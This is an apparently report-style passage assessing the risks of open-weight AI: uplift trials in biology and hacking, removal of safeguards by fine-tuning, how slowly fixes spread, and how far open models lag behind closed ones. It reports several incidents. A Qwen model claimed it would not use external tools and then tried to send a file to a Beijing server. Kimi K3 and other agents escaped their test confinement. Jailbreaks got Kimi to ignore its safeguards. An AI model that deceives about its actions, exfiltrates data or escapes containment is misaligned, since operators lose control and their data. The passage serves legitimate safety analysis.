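| Gemma (Google) | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| Mistral | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| Any open-weight family | 44.0% | 87.2% |

Open-weight models are therefore about as common as GPT in single-family papers, and Qwen accounts for half of open-weight use. Among the single-family papers for which Dunivin could establish an author's country, the open-weight share rose from 12.8% in 2023 to 35.8% in 2026. The 2026 figure is below the table's 44.0%, probably because country data were missing for most of the Qwen papers. Llama's share fell over the last year, from 12.0% to 8.6%.

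The classifiers make mistakes. The one that distinguished using a model from only mentioning it agreed with its reference labels 89% of the time, and another language model produced most of those labels. A single passage was enough for a paper to count as using a model, so long papers that name many models had more chances to be miscounted. This probably inflates the right-hand column more than the left.

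The larger difficulty is that researchers can use a model without examining it for dangers. A sociologist who has Qwen sort 10,000 newspaper articles may notice that it sorts badly, but will not learn whether it helps people make weapons. Papers that compare several models come closer to scrutiny, and nearly all of them include an open-weight model. But almost two thirds include GPT, so researchers also examine closed models, as far as a paid service allows.

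Dunivin warns against treating the growth as a turn towards open science. Dunivin estimates that in papers from Chinese institutions, researchers chose a Chinese open-weight model 37.1% of the time in 2026, compared with 9.2% in papers with no visible link to China. Researchers at Chinese institutions were no more likely than others to choose open-weight models from outside China. Researchers seem to pick a model for its price, performance and language skills, so a model that does worse on these also gets less scrutiny, however open it is.

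### What outsiders have found

Published weights let outsiders test a model and find problems, as happened with Qwen in October 2026. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells its own models to businesses and governments, asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use external tools. It then inspected the machine it was running on and tried to send a test file to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing, according to CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*. The attempt failed because the test machine had no internet connection. Many companies run a model themselves to keep their data in-house, but Cohere warned in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* that a self-hosted model could still leak data.

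Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 of the model's actions. At a rate of one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 actions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In a service that handles 10 million actions a week, it could occur up to 100 times a week. Outsiders can therefore find some rare faults too, if they run enough tests and somebody reads the results.

Other researchers doubted that the model was spying. They argued that it might have learned to save files on Alibaba's servers if the company had trained it in thousands of practice environments that stored files there, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*. They also objected to a follow-up test in which Cohere typed the beginning of a network command and let the model finish it, because this steers the model towards making a connection. Cohere replied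 that the original attempt had happened without such help, and it published its records and a script for repeating the test, as IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* reported. Anybody with the same weights could then check the claim, which came from one of Alibaba's competitors. But Cohere said it could not tell why the model made the attempt, and others with the weights could not either, because the answer lies in training data that Alibaba has not published.

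Researchers have also used open weights to test what happens to safeguards after release. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) reports that in 2025 Sokhansanj profiled 8,608 open-weight models that people had modified to stop refusing requests, and found that such models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. The developers' tests of the original models could not have produced this figure.

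A third finding came from researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and the British government's AI Security Institute, who tested whether a developer could prevent a model from learning dangerous biology. They filtered risky information out of the training data from the start and found that this could act as a safeguard, as Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reported. Llama's licence would not have let anyone run this experiment on Llama, because the experiment requires control of the training data. This supports the Open Source Initiative's view that published weights are only part of what outsiders need.

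Some findings about open-weight models don't require access to the weights. The British company Mindgard used carefully worded instructions to get two versions of Moonshot's Kimi to ignore their safeguards. This technique, called jailbreaking, is one people also use on closed models. Mindgard did not establish whether the answers would have helped anyone build a weapon.

### Getting a repair into downloaded copies

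Mindgard told Moonshot about the problem at the end of July 2026, and a description appeared in September. Moonshot then told the BBC that it valued independent tests and was reviewing the findings, according to Geekweek's *Złamano zabezpieczenia Moonshot AI. Modele Kimi zaczęły planować cyberataki i groźne działania*. Alibaba had not commented on Cohere's finding when the news came out. According to these accounts, neither finding had yet led to a corrected model. When Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max three weeks after Cohere's post, it described new safety training for weapons and cyberattacks, but not for unwanted connections.

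If the developer releases a corrected model, the fault remains in every copy that its owner doesn't replace, including those that companies have built into products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that the developer cannot guarantee that anyone will replace their copy.

The best available evidence on how often people update comes from the software they use to run models. Ollama is a popular program for downloading open-weight models and running them on one's own machine. For *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), Xu, Li and colleagues scanned the internet every day from February 2025 to February 2026 for publicly reachable Ollama servers and recorded each one's version. They found 152,137 addresses over the year.

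For each of five known security flaws, the team then followed the servers that ran a version without the fix. By the end, only 0.43% to 2.90% of them had upgraded. Between 30% and 65% had disappeared, and for each flaw roughly 900 to 1,800 new addresses appeared running an outdated version. The overall share of outdated servers still fell for most of the flaws. In one case it dropped from 61% to 41% in two months, mainly because new servers started with newer software.

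This evidence is indirect because the study measured updates to Ollama, not to the models. People who leave a server open to the internet are also probably more careless than most, and a server that moved to a new address would count as having disappeared. But the lists of installed models support the same conclusion. Meta replaced Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, yet in scans over the following year, the standard version of Llama 3 appeared about 90% as often as its direct successor. Some of those machines may have held both, and their owners had no urgent safety reason to delete the old one.

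If corrected weights spread as slowly as Ollama's fixes, u in the calculation above would be about 3%, and open release would repair under 3% of the flaws in an average copy. That is too low as an overall estimate, because many people use open-weight models through a cloud company, which can replace the model for all its customers, much as a closed developer can. Xu and colleagues also found that ten hosting companies accounted for 47% of the exposed servers they observed, so safer default settings and warnings from those companies could reach many careless owners. People also move to newer models anyway, which gradually removes old faults.

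Once users know about a flaw, they can also protect themselves even if it isn't fixed. A company that runs Qwen can block the model's connections to outside servers, as Cohere's test machine did. This protection is a real benefit of scrutiny, and it is easier when users run the model themselves.

How quickly a fix spreads depends a lot on who the flaw harms. If a model leaks its owner's data or gives the owner bad medical advice, the owner has a good reason to install a better version. If the flaw is that the model will help with a crime, the criminal would have to install the fix and has little reason to do so. The comparison with software therefore works fairly well for risks to the owner, since people who run unpatched software are usually the ones who get hacked, but badly for safeguards against misuse. Zuckerberg applied his argument about scrutiny to unintentional harm, where it is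 strongest, but his list of such harms included models that escape human control, and the owner of a faulty copy may not be the main victim of that.

### Copies with the refusals removed

Some people deliberately undo the safety work in the models they download. 10a Labs counted the results on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, from January 2024 to early March 2026. Its researchers searched for 55 terms in several languages and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. This produced 17,727 candidate repositories (pages that each hold a model or a dataset). OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted them and rejected 30% as irrelevant. The remaining 12,360 consisted of:

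- 3,471 original models whose safeguards somebody had intentionally removed
- 8,164 compressed copies of such models, which need less memory and run on ordinary computers
- 547 models made by merging others
- 178 datasets

These figures count repositories, so the number of distinct models is smaller. Nobody checked GPT-5's classifications against human judgement, and the researchers did not measure how many relevant models the search missed. The totals therefore give a rough indication of scale.

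The people who copy the models are usually different from those who modify them. More than 1,000 accounts had published originals, most of them only one, while three accounts had produced 52% of the compressed copies. Each original had an average of 2.4 copies under other accounts, in other file formats and in some cases on other sites, so deleting the original leaves the model available. One of the three large accounts had disappeared from Hugging Face by the time 10a Labs published its results, along with the 936 copies it had shared, but further copies remained elsewhere. Removal still makes a model harder for casual users to find, and because three accounts make so many of the copies, a hosting site could reduce the supply more by acting against them than by pursuing a thousand producers.

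The number of originals published each month also grew after a tool that automated the work appeared in late 2025, rising from about 89 to about 338.

Of all the repositories, 38% held models built on Chinese models, mostly Qwen, and 57% held models built on Western ones, about half of them Llama. Llama and Qwen were therefore each the base for roughly 30% of the total. The Chinese share of new repositories rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025 and has since stayed between 43% and 51%. 10a Labs attributes this to Qwen's popularity, not to a preference for Chinese models among people who remove safeguards. So closing Llama would no longer have cut off the supply, though much of it had come from Llama.

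The count does not measure harm, because a novelist or a security engineer may also want a model that refuses less. 10a Labs found 1,643 published programs that used such models and judged a quarter of the programs explicitly malicious. It could not tell whether the rest, which included chatbots and document-processing tools, served legitimate or harmful purposes.

The count does show that the model people run is often not the one the developer tested. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues more generally that a model can pass safety tests and then give rise to derivatives that would fail them, and that nobody has to test a derivative before using it. Outside scrutiny has the same gap, because researchers concentrate on a few well-known model families, while Xu and colleagues saw 26,087 differently named models on exposed servers in one year.

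### What outsiders can see of closed models

The developer of a closed model usually tests it before release and publishes the results in a system card, which describes the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. It may also invite outside evaluators, who sometimes get access the public lacks, such as to an unreleased model or a version without filters. But the developer chooses the evaluators, decides how long they have and can set conditions on what they publish. Most send requests through an interface, so they cannot study the model's internal workings, fine-tune it freely or keep a copy for later.

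This difference matters most when something goes wrong. Semafor's *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 left its confinement during a cybersecurity test in August 2026 but, unlike agents from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in recent incidents, did not try to hack into anything. Anyone with enough hardware can download K3 and study how it behaves under the same conditions. Outsiders who want to understand what the closed companies' agents did depend on the developers and on the investigators those developers admit.

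Closed developers, however, can see how people use their models. CBS News reported that Anthropic found people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Moonshot cannot do this for people who run Kimi on their own machines. Closed developers can also fix jailbreaks as people discover them, which the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* presents as an argument against open weights.

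Outsiders have trouble checking those corrections. They can confirm that the model now refuses the request that used to work, but they cannot compare the old and new weights to find out whether the developer removed the underlying problem or only blocked that wording. Once the developer has retired the old version, they also cannot test whether the correction made something else worse.

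## Experiments on what released weights add to misuse

Zuckerberg's argument about deliberate harm depends on a comparison with search engines that researchers can test directly. They give one group a model and the internet, give a similar group only the internet, and see which does better at a task an attacker would have to carry out. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls this a human uplift trial and lists two other ways to judge misuse: automated tests of the model by itself and sessions in which experts play the attacker. Only the uplift trial measures the difference a model makes to a person's performance, but it can take months and dozens of participants, so the evidence on newer models comes mostly from automated tests.

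### Meta's trials of Llama 3

Meta ran two uplift trials and described them in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its technical paper on the models.

The first trial tested whether the 405-billion-parameter model helped people with hacking. Meta recruited 62 internal volunteers, 31 with experience in offensive security and 31 novices. Each attempted one hacking challenge with only the internet, then a different one of similar difficulty with the internet and the model. Meta found that neither group completed significantly more phases of the attacks with the model.

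All the volunteers did the stage without the model first, which could have distorted the result in either direction. Practice in that stage would have made the model look more helpful than it was, and Meta still found no significant help. But a slightly harder second challenge or tiredness among the volunteers could have hidden a real benefit. Meta could have avoided this by having half the volunteers start with the model.

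In the second trial, teams of two had six hours to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Some teams had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience. The comparison teams had only the internet. The rest also had Llama 3, which Meta had connected to web search, tools for running code and hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Specialists scored the plans on measures such as scientific accuracy and probability of success. The teams with Llama did not score significantly better, either overall or when Meta separated the results by model size and type of weapon. Meta concluded that the release had a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

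The tools gave the model a good chance to help, but planning an attack on paper does not test whether anyone could carry it out. Meta wrote that it had checked the trial was large enough, but its description omits the number of teams and their scores, so readers cannot work out how large a benefit the trial might have missed. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* criticizes misuse evaluations for often being opaque in this way.

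The trials support Zuckerberg's claim for the models of mid-2024. They do less to address Mowshowitz's request that Meta test a version without safeguards, because Meta's description of the trials does not mention removing them. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta's companion study of cybersecurity risks, advised companies that host Llama 3 to use a filter, Llama Guard 3, to block requests for help with cyberattacks, but a host's filter does not affect private copies of the model.

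### Training a model for harm before releasing it

Before deciding whether to release gpt-oss, an open-weight model published in August 2025, OpenAI trained it to stop refusing unsafe requests and to be better at causing harm, because a determined attacker could do the same. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of open-weight models had been estimating harm from how often the released version refused unsafe requests. They cited Llama 3 as an example, though Meta had also run its uplift trials.

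The team imagined an attacker who had skilled engineers and at least a million dollars for computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained the larger version of gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained it to do as well as possible in biology and in hacking competitions.

The original gpt-oss scored zero on a test with long written questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%, a result that testing only the released version would have missed.

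OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with its own closed model o3. In OpenAI's biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but on most tests another open-weight model already scored about as well as the original gpt-oss. In four outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with web browsing.

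The extra training hardly helped with hacking. The model still scored below o3 on every test, and none of the models broke into any of the simulated computer networks without hints.

OpenAI, which was evaluating its own product, concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could do in biology without significantly advancing the frontier, and this contributed to its decision to release it. The comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added to existing open models, because OpenAI did not give those models the same extra training. But the experiments may understate how dangerous gpt-oss could become. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data were small and incomplete and their tools simple, so a real attacker might get further.

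The main closed model used for comparison was o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. But in July 2025 OpenAI had already treated a newer system, ChatGPT Agent, as High. Staying below o3 therefore meant staying below a model that OpenAI considered acceptable but that was no longer its most capable.

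This kind of test uses a model closer to what an attacker would have than Meta's trials did. Because it has no human participants, though, it shows what a modified model can answer but not whether a person could act on the answers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that assessing an open-weight model's worst-case risk requires studying the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning, and that researchers still do not know how to estimate this rigorously.

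### Novices at a computer and in a laboratory

Two trials published in February 2026 tested how much AI helps novices in biology, with very different results.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program, and each typically did one longer task, either with AI or without it. Participants with AI could use several models from mid-2025, including o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

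Novices with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). Four of the tests had baseline scores from experts who used the internet but no AI, and the novices with AI beat those scores on three. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not using them as effectively as they could have.

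This is strong evidence against the search-engine comparison as a general rule, because both groups could search the same public web. It also weakens the case for closed models, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information from them despite their safeguards. The main doubt is how much correct answers matter outside the test.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied that question in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had safety training but no instructions for the tasks,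 and had to choose their own materials. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

| Outcome | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, participants who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

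The first row is the main measure, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, and it shows no sign that AI helped. But so few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a benefit. The team had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete them. With the completion rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

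Pooling the results across tasks, the team estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.6. The share of people who reached each intermediate step was also higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps tracked. AI probably helped somewhat, but it is very unlikely to have quadrupled the chance of success on a typical task.

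The two trials' results are compatible if knowing what to do is only part of the difficulty of laboratory work. Both groups in Hong's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show someone how to handle cells. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for one of the core tasks, and a novice may not recognise the mistake. These findings fit Kapoor and colleagues' caution that information may not be the main obstacle to a biological attack. Hong's trial also did not test whether participants could set up a laboratory or obtain restricted materials, which an attack would require.

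Hong and colleagues used closed models, but with the safety classifiers switched off, so the result is relevant to open-weight models of similar ability, which people can run without filters. However, the models date from mid-2025, and the researchers warned against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. Novices with better models or more practice using them might have achieved more.

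Meta's trials and the two 2026 trials used different tasks and participants, so comparing them does not show how fast uplift has grown. But a developer can no longer assume that a model gives little help beyond what a search engine provides, at least for written work.

### How long safeguards last

If a model does add something to misuse, the risk after release depends partly on whether its safeguards can still keep that help from attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove the safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated attackers. It adds that attackers may also study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

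In *TamperBench* (2026), Hossain, Kowal and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, including five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. The team modified each model in nine ways and then measured how fully it answered harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. They counted only modifications that lowered the model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning by at most a tenth, because an attacker has little use for a model that agrees to everything but is no longer competent.

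All 21 models, including the five with extra protection, scored above 0.74 after the most effective modification. These models had at most eight billion parameters, far fewer than the largest Llama 3.1. The score measures whether a model gives specific and convincing answers to harmful requests, not whether someone could use those answers to cause harm.

A pilot test by Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet, had similar results. CTC's July 2026 article *Guardrails Under Test* reported almost no safeguards in open-weight models that people had altered to stop refusing requests.

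Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, reviewed research on such defences and concluded that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. Developers can at most make this so laborious that fewer people manage it. Claims about how laborious it is also need independent checks. According to Hossain and colleagues, the review observed that papers on new defences often report that they survive thousands or tens of thousands of training steps (a step is one round of adjusting the weights), but the best survive only several hundred when other researchers attack them.

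Developers therefore cannot rely on refusals to stop a determined attacker. Refusals still stop people who would not make the effort to remove them, or who use the model through a hosting company that keeps the refusals in place.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can try to prevent a model from learning dangerous material, rather than train it to withhold what it knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment by EleutherAI and the AI Security Institute that Fortune had reported on. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents about potentially dangerous biology. A program searched every document for suspicious terms, and in some versions a small language model then checked some of the flagged documents. The strictest filter removed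 between 8% and 9.5% of the documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The filtered models had much less knowledge of the dangerous topics but did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tests. The team then trained the models further on about 300 million tokens of scientific text on those topics. The filtering withstood this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as safeguards that developers add after the main training. Further training on harmless text did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid one of the leading alternative safeguards.

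This is an impressive result, but the attack was cheap. It took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost about $340 even at $10 per processor-hour. The attacker OpenAI imagined could spend about 3,000 times as much. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can stop a fairly modest effort, but a well-funded group might still succeed. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked their own models, so the result needs the same independent checks as other defences.

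Filtering failed when the team put the missing information into the prompt, because the filtered models could still use it. An attacker could exploit this by connecting a model to a search tool. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, made the models much worse at using such information. But no defence they tested withstood an attack that combined further training with information in the prompt.

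O'Brien and colleagues suggested that this weakness may matter less than it seems, because a person who can search for a passage can also read it without a model's help. Zuckerberg made a similar argument, but Zhang's trial gives reason to doubt it. Participants without AI could search for anything, but they were about a quarter as accurate as those with it. Filtering could still be useful for knowledge that is hard to find or that a novice would not know to look for.

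The team measured knowledge with multiple-choice and similar questions, which are weak evidence of whether a model could guide someone through an experiment. Models can also score well on such tests without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer got 46% of the original questions right, so the team excluded questions that models could answer from the choices alone.

Evidence on other models is mixed. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested a finer filter that removes individual words or parts of words from training data, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous material. In the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed 13 times as much training text to restore the filtered knowledge as to restore knowledge the developer had tried to erase after training. Filtering's advantage grew with model size.

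OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, but the model did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, possibly because the remaining text was enough to learn from. Casper and colleagues concluded that success probably depends on how developers filter the data, and complained that developers often do not say how much they removed. They thought that removing knowledge of an entire scientific field was more promising than filtering out a general tendency, such as producing toxic text.

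It is unclear whether filtering can work for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Removing that knowledge might stop a model from helping with attacks, but it would also take away the help for small defenders that makes open release attractive. Filtering also cannot fix models that are already public, because the developer has to do it before or during training.

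### A baseline that rises with each release

By July 2026, open-weight models could do some of the hacking that every model in OpenAI's tests had failed at a year earlier. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by the British AI Security Institute and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights. One test used a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity until then, reached step 11.

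The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had directed it to and given it initial access. Real networks may be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route for the attack. OpenAI had used different networks, so comparing the two results does not show how much models improved in between.

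Kimi K3 was well behind the most capable American models, which reached an average of 28.5 steps. But the institutes had switched off those models' safeguards for the test, and the public versions have them. Kimi K3 attempted the attacks without anyone having to remove its safeguards.

How much Kimi K3 added depends on what it is compared with. It added a great deal compared with a search engine, which cannot attack a network by itself, and an average of six steps compared with GLM-5.2. It added no new capability compared with the closed American models, but it made an existing capability available without their restrictions.

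Suppose developers compare each new model only with the best open-weight model and regard a gain of six steps as small. After Kimi K3, a second model could reach step 23 and a third step 29, slightly beyond the average of the strongest American models in this test. Each release would pass, but together they would take open models from step 11 to almost the end of the attack. Wallace and colleagues warned of this in their paper on gpt-oss and argued that developers should consider a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds.

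Zuckerberg's comparison with a search engine is closer to a fixed baseline, but search results now include AI-generated answers, which both Zhang and Hong had to keep from the comparison group. If future trials allow those answers, the measured uplift from a new model will probably shrink, even if people with a search engine have become more capable of causing harm. To keep the baseline fixed, researchers would have to keep excluding AI from the comparison group's internet access.

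## How far open and Chinese models trail the closed frontier

Zuckerberg's argument that well-equipped institutions can check bad actors depends on everyone having access to similar generations of models. In July 2026 Kimi K3 got about halfway through a simulated attack that the best American models nearly finished, so at least in hacking the generations were not very similar. Researchers usually express such a gap as capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. The lag is also relevant to the letter's prediction that Llama models would become the most advanced in the industry starting in 2025.

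Open-weight models and Chinese models are different groups, since Alibaba and other Chinese companies also sell closed models. But both groups have trailed the closed frontier by similar amounts, because most of the strongest open-weight models since DeepSeek's R1 have come from China.

### How to compute a lag

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standardised tests) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day in a period, it finds the highest-scoring open-weight model available and looks up the last date on which the best model of any kind was no better. If S(t) is the open-weight model's score on day t, and T(S) is that last date, then

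lag(t) = t − T(S(t))

The published figure is the average over all the days.

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.60. Closed models had passed that level on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.45. Kimi K2.6 was 153 days behind at release, or about five months. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, and would have reached 191 days by 28 May if nobody had done so.

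A model's lag is therefore shortest on the day it is released. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the company Artificial Analysis and found that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, while the strongest closed model at the time scored 60.

Small differences in score can change the measured lag by months. GLM-5.1, released on 7 April 2026, scored 149.94 on Epoch AI's index, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released exactly eight months earlier, scored 150.00. By these scores, GLM-5.1 was eight months behind, but the difference of 0.06 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. If GLM-5.1 counts as level with GPT-5 and with GPT-5 Pro, which scored 150.21, the next model above it is Gemini 3 Pro, and the lag falls to less than five months.

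Epoch AI deals with this by recalculating the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. By this rule, the average lag from 1 January to 28 May 2026 was four months. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher score outright would have made it six months. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

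The 5% rule favors open-weight models, so six months is probably closer to how long they take to catch up in the sense most people would mean. The gap in points, which averaged 8 in 2026 (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), supports this. Epoch AI compares that gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

### Llama and Muse Spark on the same scale

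Zuckerberg's prediction was plausible when he made it. The largest Llama 3.1 model scores 129.05 on Epoch AI's index, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month earlier, scores 130.00.

On this measure, the prediction had failed by the spring of 2025. Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released that April, scores 133.13, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, released less than two weeks before it, scores 145.07. OpenAI's o1-preview had passed Maverick's level almost seven months earlier, in September 2024. Maverick also trails another open-weight model, R1, by almost seven points, and it only ties DeepSeek-V3, which was over three months old by then.

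Meta did much better a year later with a closed model, Muse Spark. It was released in April 2026 and scores 155.11, above Kimi K2.6 at 151.60, GLM-5.1 at 149.94 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus at 149.08. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so Muse Spark is probably, but not certainly, ahead of Kimi K2.6.

These scores predate Muse Spark Open, whose weights Meta published in October 2026, so they are only a rough guide to its performance. An open-weight model with Muse Spark's score would have been among the best in April. Such a score would also be consistent with Alexandr Wang's claim that Muse Spark Open was the most capable American open-weight model, since OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model scores 140.79. But Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out in the meantime. In August, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that the two were tied on Artificial Analysis's index, and that GLM-5.3 had gained seven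 points on GLM-5.2. Muse Spark's score can't establish whether Muse Spark Open matches them, because Meta may have changed the model before publishing it. Independent tests of the published weights would be needed.

### The lag in hacking

In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the British AI Security Institute (AISI) put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on cyberattacks. AISI's earlier internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months.

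The range comes from two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, ranging from problems for technically minded beginners to ones for experts with more than ten years' experience. Models had five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier, and V4-Pro about as well as a closed model of five months earlier. The second test was the simulated company network on which AISI later tried Kimi K3. On it, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it, while V4-Pro did worse than a model that was behind the frontier even seven months earlier. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks and a model may stall through poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

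AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results, and said they do not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that the closed models Mythos Preview, from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, made in April 2026. Later evidence suggests that the lag has not kept shrinking. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an October 2026 analysis placed GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model at hacking, 6 to 7 months behind. Epoch AI used different tests from AISI, so comparing the two estimates does not show that the lag grew. Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months in a different skill, working out from photographs how furniture fits together.

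### Why the practical gap may be larger or smaller

Public benchmarks can make open-weight models look better than they are. Epoch AI notes that these models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder at raising public scores. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compared the two kinds of test and concluded that public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. Closed developers also withhold some of their best models, so the true frontier may be further ahead than the released one.

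Individuals wait longer for models they can run themselves, because few people own the servers that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 need. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card match a frontier model's performance within a year of its release.

Other testing problems make open-weight models look worse. Testers who want to keep their questions private often send them to outside hosting companies instead of the developer, and a badly configured host can lower the scores. In the American government's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. AISI did not tune its set-up to the open-weight models and thought it had slightly underestimated them.

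Lower prices also narrow the gap. AISI estimated that a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could try 71 times with V4-Pro for the price of one run with Opus. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, there would be a 97% chance that at least one of the 71 succeeded. However, repetition does not help with tasks the model cannot do at all, and many failed attempts may alert the defenders.

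Evaluators may also test closed models with some safeguards switched off, as they did when comparing them with Kimi K3. Criminals get only the public versions, with the safeguards on, so they may get more help from an open-weight model that is six months behind than from a better closed one.

### The American government's evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025 it evaluated three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) against leading American models on 19 benchmarks, according to Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. NIST announced that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption, and named censorship as a possible risk to developers, consumers and national security. Two months later, CAISI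 judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American ones.

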